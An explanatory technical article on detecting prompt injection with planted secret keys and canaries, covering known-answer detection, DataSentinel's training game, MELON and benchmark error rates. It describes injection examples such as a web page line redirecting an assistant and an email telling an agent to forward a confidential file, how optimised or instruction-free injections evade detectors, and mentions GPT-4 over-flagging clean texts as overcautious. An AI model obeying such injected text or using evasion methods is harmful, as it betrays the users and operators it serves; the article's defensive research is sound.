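# Canary strings and hidden tasks as signs that a language model's instructions have been overridden

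## Why a model's instructions can be overridden, and what a planted check does

Canary strings and hidden tasks are ways to detect prompt injection, an attack on software that runs on a large language model (a program that continues text, such as the models behind ChatGPT). In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in the model's input to make it do their task instead of the one its operator or user set. To detect this, the defender plants something outsiders should not know about, such as a random string the model must repeat, and a separate program checks whether the model still follows its real instructions. Ordinary computer security has used similar methods for decades, but they work less well with a language model because of how the model reads its input.

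### One sequence of tokens

An application built on a language model usually combines text from several parties. The operator, the company or developer that runs the application, writes a system prompt with standing instructions, such as how to answer a shop's customers. The user adds a request. The rest is untrusted text, such as a web page, an email or the output of a software tool, which the model must process but whose author has no authority to instruct it. The application joins all of this into one sequence of tokens, units about the size of a word or part of a word, and the model answers by repeatedly predicting the next token.

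Developers do label the parts of a model's input. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks messages by source. OpenAI's own system messages outrank the developer's messages, which outrank the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. OpenAI trains its models towards this rule, but says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

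The labels have a limited effect inside the model. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Ordinary models use the same embedding for a token whatever its role, as *ASIDE* (2025) points out in proposing a design with two embeddings per token, one for instructions and one for data. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" enters as the same numbers whether it came from the operator or a stranger's web page.

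Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, build a theorem on this fact. Suppose that an ideal observer sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must tell whether the text came from a trusted or an untrusted source, each being equally likely. The lowest error rate that the observer can reach is

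P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both sources produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all. Only in the second case does the error vanish. For single embeddings some overlap is certain, since instructions and web pages share a vocabulary. Deeper in the model, where a representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. The theorem rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention under that assumption, and leaves open how often any particular model will go wrong. On that question there is some experimental evidence: *ASIDE* cites earlier tests in which no model separated instructions from data reliably, and in which neither better prompts nor further training solved the problem.

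In SQL injection, a comparable attack on databases, an attacker types commands into, say, a field on a web form, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the contents of a field as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent because they only ever predict the next token. He expects that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, and he counts detection among the attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that inherently lacks it. He prefers to limit what the system can do once something has gone wrong.

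### Direct and indirect injection

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. In direct injection, the user types the instructions into the application, as when a customer tells a shop's assistant to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect injection, someone without access to the application leaves the instructions in material that the application will later read.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, but the page's author has added a line telling AI systems to write a poem about the sea instead. Summarising the page is the target task, and writing the poem is the injected task. The injection has failed if the assistant summarises the page without writing the poem, even if it remarks on the odd line. A defender wants to detect an override, which happens when the model acts on the injected task instead of, or as well as, the target task.

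*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) puts this in symbols, where f is the model, s is the target instruction, x is the clean page and ‖ joins two texts. Normally f(s ‖ x) gives the summary. The attacker leaves s unchanged but replaces x with a contaminated page x′ such that f(s ‖ x′) gives the poem.

Some manipulations of a model do not override its instructions. For example, a spammer may reword an advertisement until a spam-filtering model labels it harmless. The model has made a mistake, but it is still following its instructions to filter spam. A check on whether the model follows its instructions therefore has little to detect, and Liu and colleagues report that their own detector is less effective when the injected task is the same as the target task.

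### Two ancestors in computer security

The first ancestor is the stack canary. When a program calls a function, it stores a return address on the stack, a region of working memory, to mark where it should resume once the function ends. Buffers, the fixed stretches of memory that hold input, lie close by. If the program does not check the length of its input, an attacker can send a string that runs past the end of a buffer and overwrites the return address, so that the program resumes at code the attacker chose. Input that should have been only data then controls what the program does, as it does when text overrides a language model's instructions.

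*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) modifies a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, so that each function places a "canary" word next to the return address. Just before the function returns, added instructions compare that word with a stored copy. If the two differ, the process shuts down, because an unknown amount of its memory is already corrupt. An attacker could guess a fixed value and write it back, so the program picks a set of random words each time it starts.

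Cowan and colleagues assume that the return address is unaltered if and only if the canary is unaltered. They concede that this is not true in general, but it holds for buffer overflows because an overflow writes bytes in sequence and can hardly reach the return address without disturbing the word beside it. Every existing exploit they tested failed once they had recompiled the faulty code with the canary. However, one exploit targeted a different piece of memory and failed only because the extra word had shifted the layout of the stack. Cowan (1997) had already cautioned on the Bugtraq mailing list that StackGuard protects only the return address. He was replying to a recollection of an early version of Unix that stored the flag recording a user's login next to an input buffer, where an overflow could change the flag without touching a return address.

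The other ancestor is the honeytoken, a piece of data with no authorised use, which serves to catch people looking where they should not. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word in a mailing-list message in February 2003. Lance Spitzner replied with enthusiasm (2003) and then developed the idea in an article for Symantec (2003). In his main example, a hospital adds a medical record in the name of John F. Kennedy to its database. No such patient exists, so no employee has a reason to open the record, and the hospital can tell that an access is suspicious without a model of normal behaviour. Spitzner cautioned that the employee may be an intruder or may simply be confused, and that it takes other tools to find out which.

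### Where the likeness to the stack canary ends

The nearest equivalent of a stack canary for language models is known-answer detection. The defender gives a model a suspect text with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat a secret key, and raises an alarm if the key is missing from the output. As in StackGuard, a program can check for an exact match with the original. But a canary word stays in memory unless something overwrites it, whereas a model sometimes fails to repeat the key even when the text is harmless. Liu and colleagues found that known-answer detection with an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to a tenth of the clean texts for some target tasks.

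The assumption also weakens in the other direction. An overflow has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, but a language model can take up an injected task without dropping the key, and a single reply could contain both the key and the task's output. "If and only if" therefore becomes a correlation, and researchers have to measure its strength for each model and each kind of text.

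### What the designs have in common

Planted checks vary, but they share four parts: a secret, an expected behaviour, a checker outside the model, and a response. In known-answer detection, the secret is the key, the expected behaviour is to repeat it, the checker compares two strings, and the response is to keep the suspect text away from the model that does the user's work.

The checker is outside the model because a model judging whether a text contains an injection must read that text in the same stream as the question, so the text may influence the verdict. A string comparison follows no instructions, so the text cannot sway it in this way, but the string it checks is still the output of a model that has read the untrusted text. A planted check therefore does not fully qualify for the exemption that Pant and colleagues make in their theorem for systems in which an external mechanism,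 free of the model's direct control, decides what may happen.

Two related defences fall outside this family because each lacks either the secret or the checker. *MetaPI* (2026), a paper on prompt injection benchmarks, describes spotlighting, which wraps each tool output in a random delimiter and tells the model that everything between the delimiters is data. The delimiter is a secret, but spotlighting has no checker, so it cannot raise an alarm. PromptArmor, another defence in the same comparison, detects injections without a secret by having a second model inspect each tool output and removing any passage that this model flags.

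For StackGuard, Cowan and colleagues proposed restarting an attacked program in a slower mode that blocks all writes to the return address, which is less drastic than shutting it down. An application with a language model could similarly keep running after an alarm, but with fewer permissions or with a person approving each action.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of how defences hold up against attackers who adapt to them, gives the name "secret-knowledge defences" to methods that detect prompt injection using information the attacker is assumed not to have. Its two examples are DataSentinel, the trained form of known-answer detection that Liu and colleagues developed, and MELON, which compares two runs of the same model. It calls the secret in both a "canary" signal that the model might reveal. This is slightly misleading for DataSentinel, where the model is supposed to reveal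 the key and a missing key is treated as a sign of injection. It is clearer to use "secret key" for a string that must appear and "canary" for one that must not.

### Three kinds of check

MELON is a defence for agents, which are models that act through tools such as an email program or a file store, and it plants no string. According to *MetaPI*, at each step it runs the model again without the user's task but with the accumulated tool outputs, and flags any proposed action that closely resembles one from the second run. If the agent would send the same email without the user's request, the request probably did not cause the email.

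*AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, uses a canary in the narrower sense. It assigns a unique marker to records that belong to another customer and that the model has no permission to use, and it omits the marker from a matching control case. If the marker turns up in a reply, the evaluator can identify exactly what the model disclosed.

These checks observe different things, and their alarms are evidence of different failures. One is a loss of integrity, in which someone without authority has steered the model, and the other is a loss of confidentiality, in which protected text has reached somewhere it should not be.

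| What should hold | What raises the alarm | What the alarm is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The secret must appear | The key is missing from the output | Lost integrity: the text diverted the model that read it |
| The action must depend on the user's task | A similar action occurs with the user's task removed | Lost integrity: untrusted text prompted the action |
| The secret must not appear | The canary turns up in an output or an outgoing request | Lost confidentiality: protected text has leaked, whatever the cause |

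The evidence in each row is indirect. If the defender uses a separate detection model, a missing key shows that the text diverted that model, but the model doing the user's work may still have followed its original instructions. A leaked canary does not prove that an injection took place, because a model may disclose protected text through an ordinary error. An override can also be complete without revealing any canary, as it would be if the model wrote the poem about the sea.

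### Counting the errors

Researchers measure a detector's reliability with two rates. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of contaminated inputs that it passes. A defender can bring either rate to zero by flagging nothing or flagging everything, so neither rate means much without the other. At a false positive rate of one in ten, a service that reads 10,000 clean pages a day would produce 1,000 false alarms daily, and Liu and colleagues expect that developers would eventually abandon such a detector.

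"Contaminated" in these definitions means that the input contains an injected prompt, whether or not the prompt works. The false negative rate therefore differs from the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the injected task. An injection that evades the detector counts as a false negative, but it may do no harm because the working model may not follow it. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore evaluates DataSentinel on both whether an input evades the detector and whether it makes the model perform a different task.

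## Asking for a secret answer while ignoring the text

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, credit known-answer detection to a 2022 Twitter post by Yohei Nakajima. The method runs a short test on a suspect text, separate from the user's task.

### The test, step by step

The detector has a detection model g, a detection instruction s_d and a program that handles the secret key k. To test a text x, the program does the following:

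1. It draws k at random. Published tests have used seven characters.
2. It writes k into the detection instruction, which tells the model to repeat k once while ignoring the text that follows.
3. It appends x to the instruction.
4. It runs g on the joined text, s_d ‖ x.
5. It looks for k in the output.

The program flags x as contaminated if

k ∉ g(s_d ‖ x)

and passes x as clean otherwise.

Suppose the key is QVTRXLM and the text is the web page about growing tomatoes. The detection model reads an instruction to repeat QVTRXLM, then several paragraphs about soil and watering. It replies "QVTRXLM", so the program finds the key and passes the page to the model that will summarise it. Now suppose the page's author has added the line telling AI systems to write a poem about the sea. If the detection model follows that line, it replies with a poem, so the program finds no key and blocks the page.

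The program checks only whether the output contains the exact key. It would also have flagged the page if the model had summarised the tomato advice, refused to answer or got one letter of the key wrong. It accepts any output that contains the key, even with a polite sentence around it or a poem after it.

The test uses neither the user's request nor the application's system prompt, so a third party can run one detector for many applications, as Liu and colleagues propose in DataSentinel. But the test only shows how g responds to the text under the detection instruction, which may differ from how the working model responds to it.

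### Susceptibility as the sensor

A more obvious way to detect an injection is to ask a model whether the text contains one. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this in their 2023 benchmark by asking OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it would allow the text to reach a chatbot. GPT-4 caught every contaminated text but rejected between 15% and 93% of the clean ones, depending on the kind of text. They suspect that GPT-4's training had made it too cautious. In the DataSentinel study, Liu and colleagues put a plainer question to Mistral-7B, a much smaller open model, and it flagged between 89% and 100% of the clean texts.

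Known-answer detection relies on the weakness that makes prompt injection possible, not on the model's opinion of the text. A text that can divert language models will probably divert the one used for detection too, and the output will show it. The task is trivial so that failure has few other explanations. Almost any model can repeat seven characters, so a missing key suggests that something in the text redirected the model.

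Recent evidence supports watching what a model does instead of asking it to judge a text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, tested models both as detectors and as agents carrying out users' tasks. Some models recognised injections when asked to look for them, yet followed the same injections while working. A model's judgement of a text is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. This result is also a reason for caution about known-answer detection, because a model that ignores an injection while repeating a key may still follow it while doing the user's task.

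The inference can fail even if nobody is trying to beat the detector. A clean text can distract the model. Recipes, manuals and lists of homework questions consist largely of instructions, which a model may start to follow or answer. In a long text, the request for the key may also have less influence by the time the model begins its reply. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for their trained detector, which may flag harmless instructions that a user has put in the data to guide a chatbot. The detector responds to the presence of an instruction and cannot tell whether its author had any authority to give it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the detector more context, such as the chat history.

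The opposite failure occurs when the detection model is more robust than the working model it protects. Suppose the detection model ignores the line about the poem, as a well-behaved model should, and returns the key. The program then passes the page as clean, and the injection reaches the working model, which may follow it.

Using the same robust model for both the test and the real task did not make detection reliable when Liu and colleagues tried it. The reasoning behind this defence is that a model that ignores the injection during the test should also ignore it at work. They used two models whose developers had trained them to disregard instructions in data, one with a method called StruQ and the other with SecAlign. The target task was to detect hateful posts, the injected task was to judge the sentiment of a sentence, and the experimenters optimised the injections with knowledge of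 the detector. Neither model raised a false alarm, but the StruQ model missed 99% of the contaminated texts and the SecAlign model missed 95%.

Most of these misses did not lead to an override. Among the texts that passed the test, 5% with the StruQ model and 4% with the SecAlign model still made the working model complete the injected task. The reply is therefore mostly right about overrides, but it offers no guarantee, because how likely a model is to follow an injection depends on the instruction that comes before it. Even without an override, the injections lowered scores on hate detection, from 0.65 to 0.45 for the StruQ model and from 0.70 to 0.50 for the SecAlign model. These figures come from one pair of tasks and a strong attacker, so they do not show how often a robust detection model would miss ordinary injections.

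Because the detector relies on a model that injected text can divert, it can also get worse when its owner replaces that model with a better one. In the 2023 benchmark, injections tended to work better on larger models, with a correlation of 0.63 between size and attack success across ten models. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger models were easier to divert because they were better at following instructions. A capable model could therefore also be a sensitive detector then. Developers have since trained models to give less weight to instructions in untrusted text, and the better this training works, the less useful an off-the-shelf model is as a detector.

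### The first measurements

The 2023 benchmark covered seven language tasks, including spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served as both a target task and an injected task, which gave 49 combinations. The experimenters sampled 100 clean texts for each target task and 100 contaminated texts for each combination. GPT-4 was the detection model. The main test used the benchmark's strongest attack, which combined several earlier techniques.

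Known-answer detection did best of the five detectors compared. Two of the others measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They missed most of the contaminated texts because an injection usually reads like normal prose. Another checked whether the application's answer had a valid form, such as "spam" or "not spam". It missed every injection into grammar correction and summarisation, where almost any text could be a valid answer.

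The table shows these results next to the false positive rates that Liu and colleagues later measured with Mistral-7B. The false negative rates are averages over the seven injected tasks.

| Target task that supplied the texts | False positives, GPT-4 (2023) | False negatives, GPT-4 (2023) | False positives, Mistral-7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate sentence detection | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Grammar correction | 0% | 12% | 5% |
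| Hate detection | 7% | 3% | 9% |
| Natural language inference | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Sentiment analysis | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Spam detection | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 0% | 3% | 10% |

The detector's input does not include the target instruction, so differences between the rows reflect the texts, not the tasks. GPT-4's only false alarms came from the texts for hate detection. Refusals may have caused these, since a model that declines to process an offensive post does not output the key. The zeros are also uncertain, because a detector with an actual false positive rate of 3% would raise no alarms on 100 clean texts about one time in twenty.

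The miss rates are less reassuring for some other attacks. Liu and colleagues also tested four simpler attacks, with sentiment analysis as the injected task. The detector caught every text made with one of them. With the other three, it missed 53%, 76% and 86% of the contaminated texts from the grammar task, though far fewer for most other tasks. In those three cases, the missed texts still redirected the working model, which scored between 0.75 and 0.92 on the injected task.

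The strongest attack was among the easiest to detect. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that it displaces whatever instruction comes before it, including the detection instruction, so the model leaves the key out of its response. The simpler attacks sometimes displaced the target instruction but not the detection instruction. This kind of detector is therefore most sensitive to injections that would divert a model in almost any setting, and less sensitive to those that work only in some settings. The benchmark tried only one wording of the detection instruction, and Liu and colleagues suggested looking for one that injections displace more easily.

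### Later measurements

The DataSentinel study repeated the test with Mistral-7B in place of GPT-4. False alarms now occurred with every kind of text. The study also tested injections that a search algorithm had optimised to divert the working model. The detector's false negative rate against these injections ranged from 0% to 21% across injected tasks and was highest for hate detection.

Some of the increase in false alarms probably comes from the change of model, since the tasks and the wording of the instruction were almost the same as in 2023. The error rate of known-answer detection therefore depends on the detection model and the kind of text it reads, so a defender can't look up a single figure. Liu and colleagues were also measuring a baseline against which to show the benefit of fine-tuning (further training) the detection model. Even so, the version without fine-tuning did well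 compared with other detectors. Meta's PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier, missed none of the optimised injections but flagged at least 60% of the clean texts for every task.

Both studies used short, tidy texts from standard language datasets, which are easier to handle than web pages. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve detectors, including known-answer detection, on material that agents meet when they browse. Its text collection has 2,707 benign segments, such as forum comments, emails and parts of web pages, and 991 malicious ones. Two human annotators checked each malicious segment and found no explicit instruction in 390 of them. These segments try to influence an agent through the content or context they supply.

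The detectors that worked had moderate to high accuracy on attacks with explicit instructions but largely failed on attacks without them. This general result fits how known-answer detection works. If a text contains no instructions, the detection model has nothing to follow in place of its own instruction and will normally return the key. The working model may still be misled, because its task requires it to use the text's content. Combining several detectors caught more attacks but produced slightly more false alarms.

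Small error rates also add up when an agent tests a site piece by piece. In the arrangement that *WAInjectBench* considers, the agent may leave a website as soon as a detector flags anything it has observed there. If the detector flags 1% of clean segments and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 clean segments is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.40

so the agent would wrongly abandon two in five harmless sites of that size. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because segments from one site resemble each other, but a rate that looks negligible for a single text may still be too high for an agent.

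Newer models still raise false alarms under the rival method, which asks them directly whether a text contains an injection. *BrowseSafe++* tested sixteen models as detectors on pairs of web pages, one with an injection and one without. Most of the pairs came from injections found on live websites. The highest-scoring model flagged between 13.8% and 15.1% of the benign pages, depending on whether it read the page as HTML, as simplified text or in the form that screen readers use. These rates are about the same as the lowest rates for direct questions in the 2023 benchmark and below all the other direct-question rates in the two earlier studies, though the texts and prompts differ too much for a close comparison. They are also above the highest rate in the table for known-answer detection, but this doesn't show that the older method is better, because the table's texts were much easier.

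Published error rates for defences in general tend to be optimistic. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, argue that earlier studies tested too narrow a range of prompts and paid too little attention to attacks designed for the defence being tested. In their broader tests, existing defences performed worse than their developers had reported. Their criticism has some credibility because several of them also worked on the 2023 benchmark and on DataSentinel.

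### Before or after the working run

In the form described so far, the detector tests each text before the working model reads it, which adds one query per text. On Liu and colleagues' hardware, a query to the detection model took about 1.6 seconds and the working model took 15.3 seconds to process a task, so the test added roughly a tenth to the total time. An agent incurs this delay repeatedly, because each web page or tool output needs its own test.

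*Canary* (2023), a small open-source program, applies the same idea to messages from users. Despite its name, it relies on a secret key rather than a canary. For every message, it generates a new ten-character key and asks a weakly protected model to copy the message and the key, unchanged, into a structured record. Ordinary code then compares the result with the expected record and passes the message to the main system if they match.

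This check is stricter than a search for the key, because a model that returns the key but also obeys the message will usually corrupt the record, which the program will detect. However, the model now has to copy the whole message without error, which takes longer and makes false alarms more likely as messages grow. The prompt also permits the model to change the record if the message contains an instruction to do so, which makes the model easier to divert on purpose.

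*Canary* states its main assumption, which is that the screening model must have weaker protections than the system behind it. It also cautions that this may not always be enough. A complex application that passes text through several prompts is generally easier to subvert than a single simple prompt, so a message might pass the screen and still divert the main system. *Canary* recommends using the screen alongside other protections, such as checks on the output.

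The alternative is to put the question into the working prompt. In the version of known-answer detection that *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes, the defender adds a question with a known answer to the user's request and checks whether the answer appears in the model's final output. This avoids a separate query and tests the working model itself, rather than a stand-in, while it processes the text under the user's real instruction.

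They object that the alarm comes only after the model has run, when the attack may already have succeeded. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an inbox in which one email contains an instruction to forward a confidential file. If the agent sends the file before writing its summary, the program detects that the known answer is missing and raises the alarm too late to get the file back.

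The objection is sound for agents, which act while they run. It matters less for an application that only produces text, because the program can hold back the reply until it has checked for the secret answer. It does not apply to the version that Liu and colleagues measured, in which flagged text never reaches the working model. A developer can test a substitute model early, or test the working model itself and risk detecting an override too late.

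An early alarm keeps the injection away from the working model, but it also blocks the rest of the text, so the user who wanted a summary of the tomato page gets nothing. According to the 2023 benchmark, the field had no way to recover the clean text from a contaminated one, so detection alone still ends in a denial of service. Someone who only wants to stop an assistant from reading a page can do so with an injection that the detector catches.

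## Training a detector to be easily diverted

Known-answer detection works only if injected text diverts the detection model, yet developers increasingly train their models to resist such text. For DataSentinel, Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the detection model to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. They kept the detection rule, which flags a text when the key is missing from the model's output. A model that follows nearly every instruction it finds will omit the key for nearly every contaminated text.

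### Why a weak model can be a good sensor

An easily diverted model would be dangerous in an email assistant, but the detection model is used only for detection. It needs no tools or access to the user's files, and the program can discard its output after searching it for the key. If a web page diverts the model into writing a poem, nobody receives the poem. An electrical fuse is similar in that it melts before the wiring does and is cheap to replace.

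Using two models also helps because the working model should ignore instructions in untrusted text while the detection model should follow them, and a single model can't do both well. Liu and colleagues present DataSentinel as a complement to a working model that is already somewhat resistant to these instructions, such as the StruQ and SecAlign models.

Besides making the model easy to divert, the training must teach it to repeat the key when the text is clean, even if the text is a recipe or a manual full of harmless instructions. A model that never repeated the key would block every harmless page.

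### The training objective

Liu and colleagues use cross-entropy loss, written ℓ, a standard training measure of how far a model is from the desired output. For the detection model g, the loss ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x)) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that g outputs the key k after reading the detection instruction s_d and the text x. The loss falls as this probability rises, from about 4.6 at one in a hundred to about 0.7 at one half.

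The objective combines a part C for clean texts x with a part A for contaminated texts x′:

C = average of ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x))

A = average of max over x′ of [ −ℓ(k, g(s_d ‖ x′)) − α · ℓ(y′, f(s ‖ x′)) ]

min over g of [ A + β · C ]

Here f is the working model, s is the target instruction and y′ is the output that would complete the injected task, such as the poem. The average in A runs over pairs of a target task and an injected task.

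Lowering C makes the key more likely on clean texts, which reduces false alarms. The weight β determines how much this counts. The first term in A has a minus sign, so lowering that term raises the loss, which makes the key less likely on contaminated texts and reduces misses.

The "max" in A represents an attacker, simulated by the defender, who chooses the contaminated text that makes the bracket as large as possible. The bracket is large when the detection model returns the key, so that the text evades detection, and when the working model produces y′, so that the attack succeeds. The weight α determines how much success against the working model counts. Training then adjusts the detection model to make the bracket small. This is called a minimax problem because training minimises the quantity that the attacker maximises. Liu and colleagues describe it as a game between the detector and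 the attacker.

The term with α does not contain g, so training the detector cannot change it. Its purpose is to keep the simulated texts harmful. Without it, the attacker could evade detection with a text that diverts no model, and training would teach the detector to lose the key on harmless texts. The experiments fit this explanation. Values of α below 0.001 led to many false alarms. Values above 1,000 led to many misses, presumably because the simulated texts were barely optimized to evade detection.

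Liu and colleagues report many misses when β is very small and many false alarms when it is very large. This description may be a mistake, because the formula implies the reverse. A small β removes the incentive to repeat the key on clean texts, which should cause false alarms. Both error rates stayed low over a wide range of β values, and the team set both weights to 1.

### Training in rounds

An exact solution is impractical, because the hardest contaminated text changes whenever the detection model changes. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate between the two sides. Their training material consists of 500 short news texts from a dataset called Gigaword, each with an instruction to summarise it in no more than ten words. In each round, the program does the following:

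1. It sets aside one of the 500 tasks as the injected task and uses the others as target tasks.
2. It holds the detection model fixed and looks for contaminated texts that evade it while still diverting the working model.
3. It holds those texts fixed and adjusts the detection model in 500 small steps, each of which uses two contaminated texts and two clean ones.

The next round begins with the improved detector, so the program has to find texts that evade the new version. Liu and colleagues used three rounds. Both error rates stayed close to zero after more than two rounds. The detector performed worse when trained on fewer than about 400 texts.

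The simulated attacker has an advantage over a real one because it knows the secret key. However, to save time, the program uses the same attack pattern for all the texts in a round instead of tailoring it to each one. Liu and colleagues concede that this may weaken the attack.

Liu and colleagues used one fixed key by default and did not vary it in their experiments on the training settings. A deployed detector would need to change its key, and the published error rates do not show whether the trained model repeats a new key as reliably as the fixed one.

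### Results on the original benchmark

In the main experiment, Mistral-7B was the detection model and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size, was the working model. Liu and colleagues reused the seven tasks from the 2023 benchmark in all 49 pairings and tested nine existing attacks, six written by hand and three optimised by search algorithms.

Seven of the attacks work with any injected task, so each supplied 100 contaminated texts for every pairing. The remaining two have a single goal: one makes the application refuse to do its work, and the other steals its instructions. Each of these supplied 100 texts for every target task. The total was

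7 × 4,900 + 2 × 700 = 35,700

contaminated texts, in addition to 700 clean ones.

DataSentinel flagged one of the 700 clean texts. Liu and colleagues say it missed at most 7% of the contaminated texts for any attack, although the highest figure in their tables for individual pairings is 2%. The attack patterns differed from the one the program had found during training, and six of the seven tasks used other datasets. The detector had therefore learned to do more than recognise its training examples.

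Liu and colleagues also compared DataSentinel with other detectors built on Mistral-7B. In the table, the false positive rates cover the seven target tasks. The false negative rates cover the seven injected tasks and come from the optimised attack that worked best against the undefended working model.

| What the detection model does | Training | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
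| Answers whether the text contains an injection | None | 89–100% | 8–100% |
| Classifies the text as clean or contaminated | Fixed examples | 10–98% | 20–55% |
| Classifies the text as clean or contaminated | Game against a simulated attacker | 30–72% | 13–57% |
| Repeats the key (known-answer detection) | None | 1–10% | 0–21% |
| Repeats the key (DataSentinel) | Game against a simulated attacker | 0–1% | 0–1% |

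The classifier trained against a simulated attacker is the most useful comparison, because it differs from DataSentinel mainly in its task. Its much higher error rates suggest that training against an attacker does not fully explain DataSentinel's results, and that repeating a key is a better test than choosing a label. However, the classifiers may have been poorly trained, which would make the comparison less fair. The one trained on fixed examples flagged 55% of the clean texts from Gigaword, even though its training examples came from the same dataset.

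Liu and colleagues also trained a version of DataSentinel on simple, fixed injections, without the game. It raised nine false alarms on the 700 clean texts, compared with 52 for the untrained detector and one for the full version. Fine-tuning alone therefore accounted for most of the reduction. Liu and colleagues credit the game with making the detector more resistant to attackers who know how it works.

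### Cost and transfer between models

Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which would cost $0.90 to rent, and a defender needs to do it only once. The choice of detection model made little difference on these texts. LLaMA2-7B had a false positive rate of 3% and missed no contaminated texts, while LLaMA3-8B-Instruct had a false positive rate of 1% and missed at most 2%. A model with one billion parameters had an average false positive rate of 0% and missed 1%. It took 0.7 seconds per text, less than half as long as Mistral-7B.

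A company that sells a detector may not know which working model its customers use. Liu and colleagues tested this case by training DataSentinel with LLaMA3-8B-Instruct as the working model and then optimising injections against four others. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, the detector missed 0% of the injections made for OpenChat, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and 1% of those made for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct.

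This result is plausible because the detector does not use the working model. Text that diverts a different working model usually still contains an instruction, and the detection model responds to instructions. But all four models were fairly small and open, so the test does not show whether the result extends to the large commercial models that many applications use.

### When the injected task is the same as the target task

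An attacker who wants a model to do a different task normally has to include an instruction. For example, a hotel review would have to contain an instruction to write a poem to make a model write one. An attacker who only wants to change the result of the original task may not need an instruction. A spammer, for instance, can reword an advertisement until a filter labels it harmless. The reworded advertisement contains only data. It is an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model do its assigned task incorrectly, and such inputs are notoriously hard to detect.

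Liu and colleagues measured this limit with texts they optimised against the detector, always using sentiment analysis as the injected task. When the target task was also sentiment analysis, DataSentinel missed 87% of the texts and the untrained detector missed 93%, so the training helped little. For each of the other six target tasks, DataSentinel missed at most 6%.

DataSentinel's weakness appears when the attacker can leave out the instruction, which a matching task makes possible. Seven of the nine existing attacks also included texts that paired sentiment analysis with itself, but DataSentinel caught all of these because they still contained an instruction. Liu and colleagues tried only one matching pair in the optimised test, so the miss rate could be quite different for other tasks.

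The limit affects some common applications, including spam filtering, the screening of job applications and the review of academic papers. People have reasons to influence these systems, and they want the model to do its usual task but give a favourable result. Liu and colleagues suggest that a detector could also check the text's meaning or grammar for signs of manipulation, but they leave this to future work.

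### Tests on other kinds of text

The original test texts are short, so an injection makes up a large part of what the detection model reads. Three later papers tested DataSentinel on other material, but none is a neutral replication. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, and was written by four people who had all worked on DataSentinel. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) and *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) came from groups that had no part in DataSentinel, but each paper introduced a rival detector.

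*PromptSleuth* reports no errors for DataSentinel on the original benchmark, which gives the published results some outside support. DataSentinel did much worse in other tests. The table includes AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and three assistants from *PVDetector* that accept only certain requests. The long documents are academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads.

| Material | Clean texts flagged | Contaminated texts missed |
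|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, existing attacks | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| AgentDojo | 0.01% | 49% |
| Messages to a recipe assistant | 37–40% | 3–39% |
| Messages to a careers adviser | 0% | 4–51% |
| Messages to a factory monitor | 0% | 50–90% |
| Long synthetic documents | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Long real documents | 63–100% | 0–7% |

DataSentinel's low miss rates on long documents are misleading because it also flagged many clean ones. It flagged every academic paper, clean or contaminated, so an alarm provided no information. It flagged 86% of the contaminated synthetic email threads but also 77% of the clean ones. It did best on code changes, where it caught every injection but still flagged 54% of the clean synthetic texts. The untrained known-answer detector flagged every clean document of every kind, so fine-tuning helped, but not enough to make DataSentinel usable.

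*LongPIBench* suggests two possible reasons why defences get worse as texts get longer, though it does not establish either. Harmless text may dilute the signal, and the position of an instruction may change its influence. Both could apply to DataSentinel, and training on short news texts would not have prepared its detection model for either problem.

Splitting the documents did not solve the problem. In this test, a document counted as contaminated if the detector flagged any of its segments. Shorter segments generally led to fewer misses but more false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance between the two at any segment length.

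*LongPIBench* also tested PromptLocate, a newer method designed to find and remove the injected passage after detection, so that the working model can process the rest. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 94% to 100% of the synthetic documents, depending on the task. With DataSentinel detecting injections and PromptLocate removing them, it still succeeded on 32% to 56%. DataSentinel had flagged all the contaminated documents except some of the emails, so most of these failures occurred during PromptLocate's search and removal. On three benchmarks with shorter texts, the same combination reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

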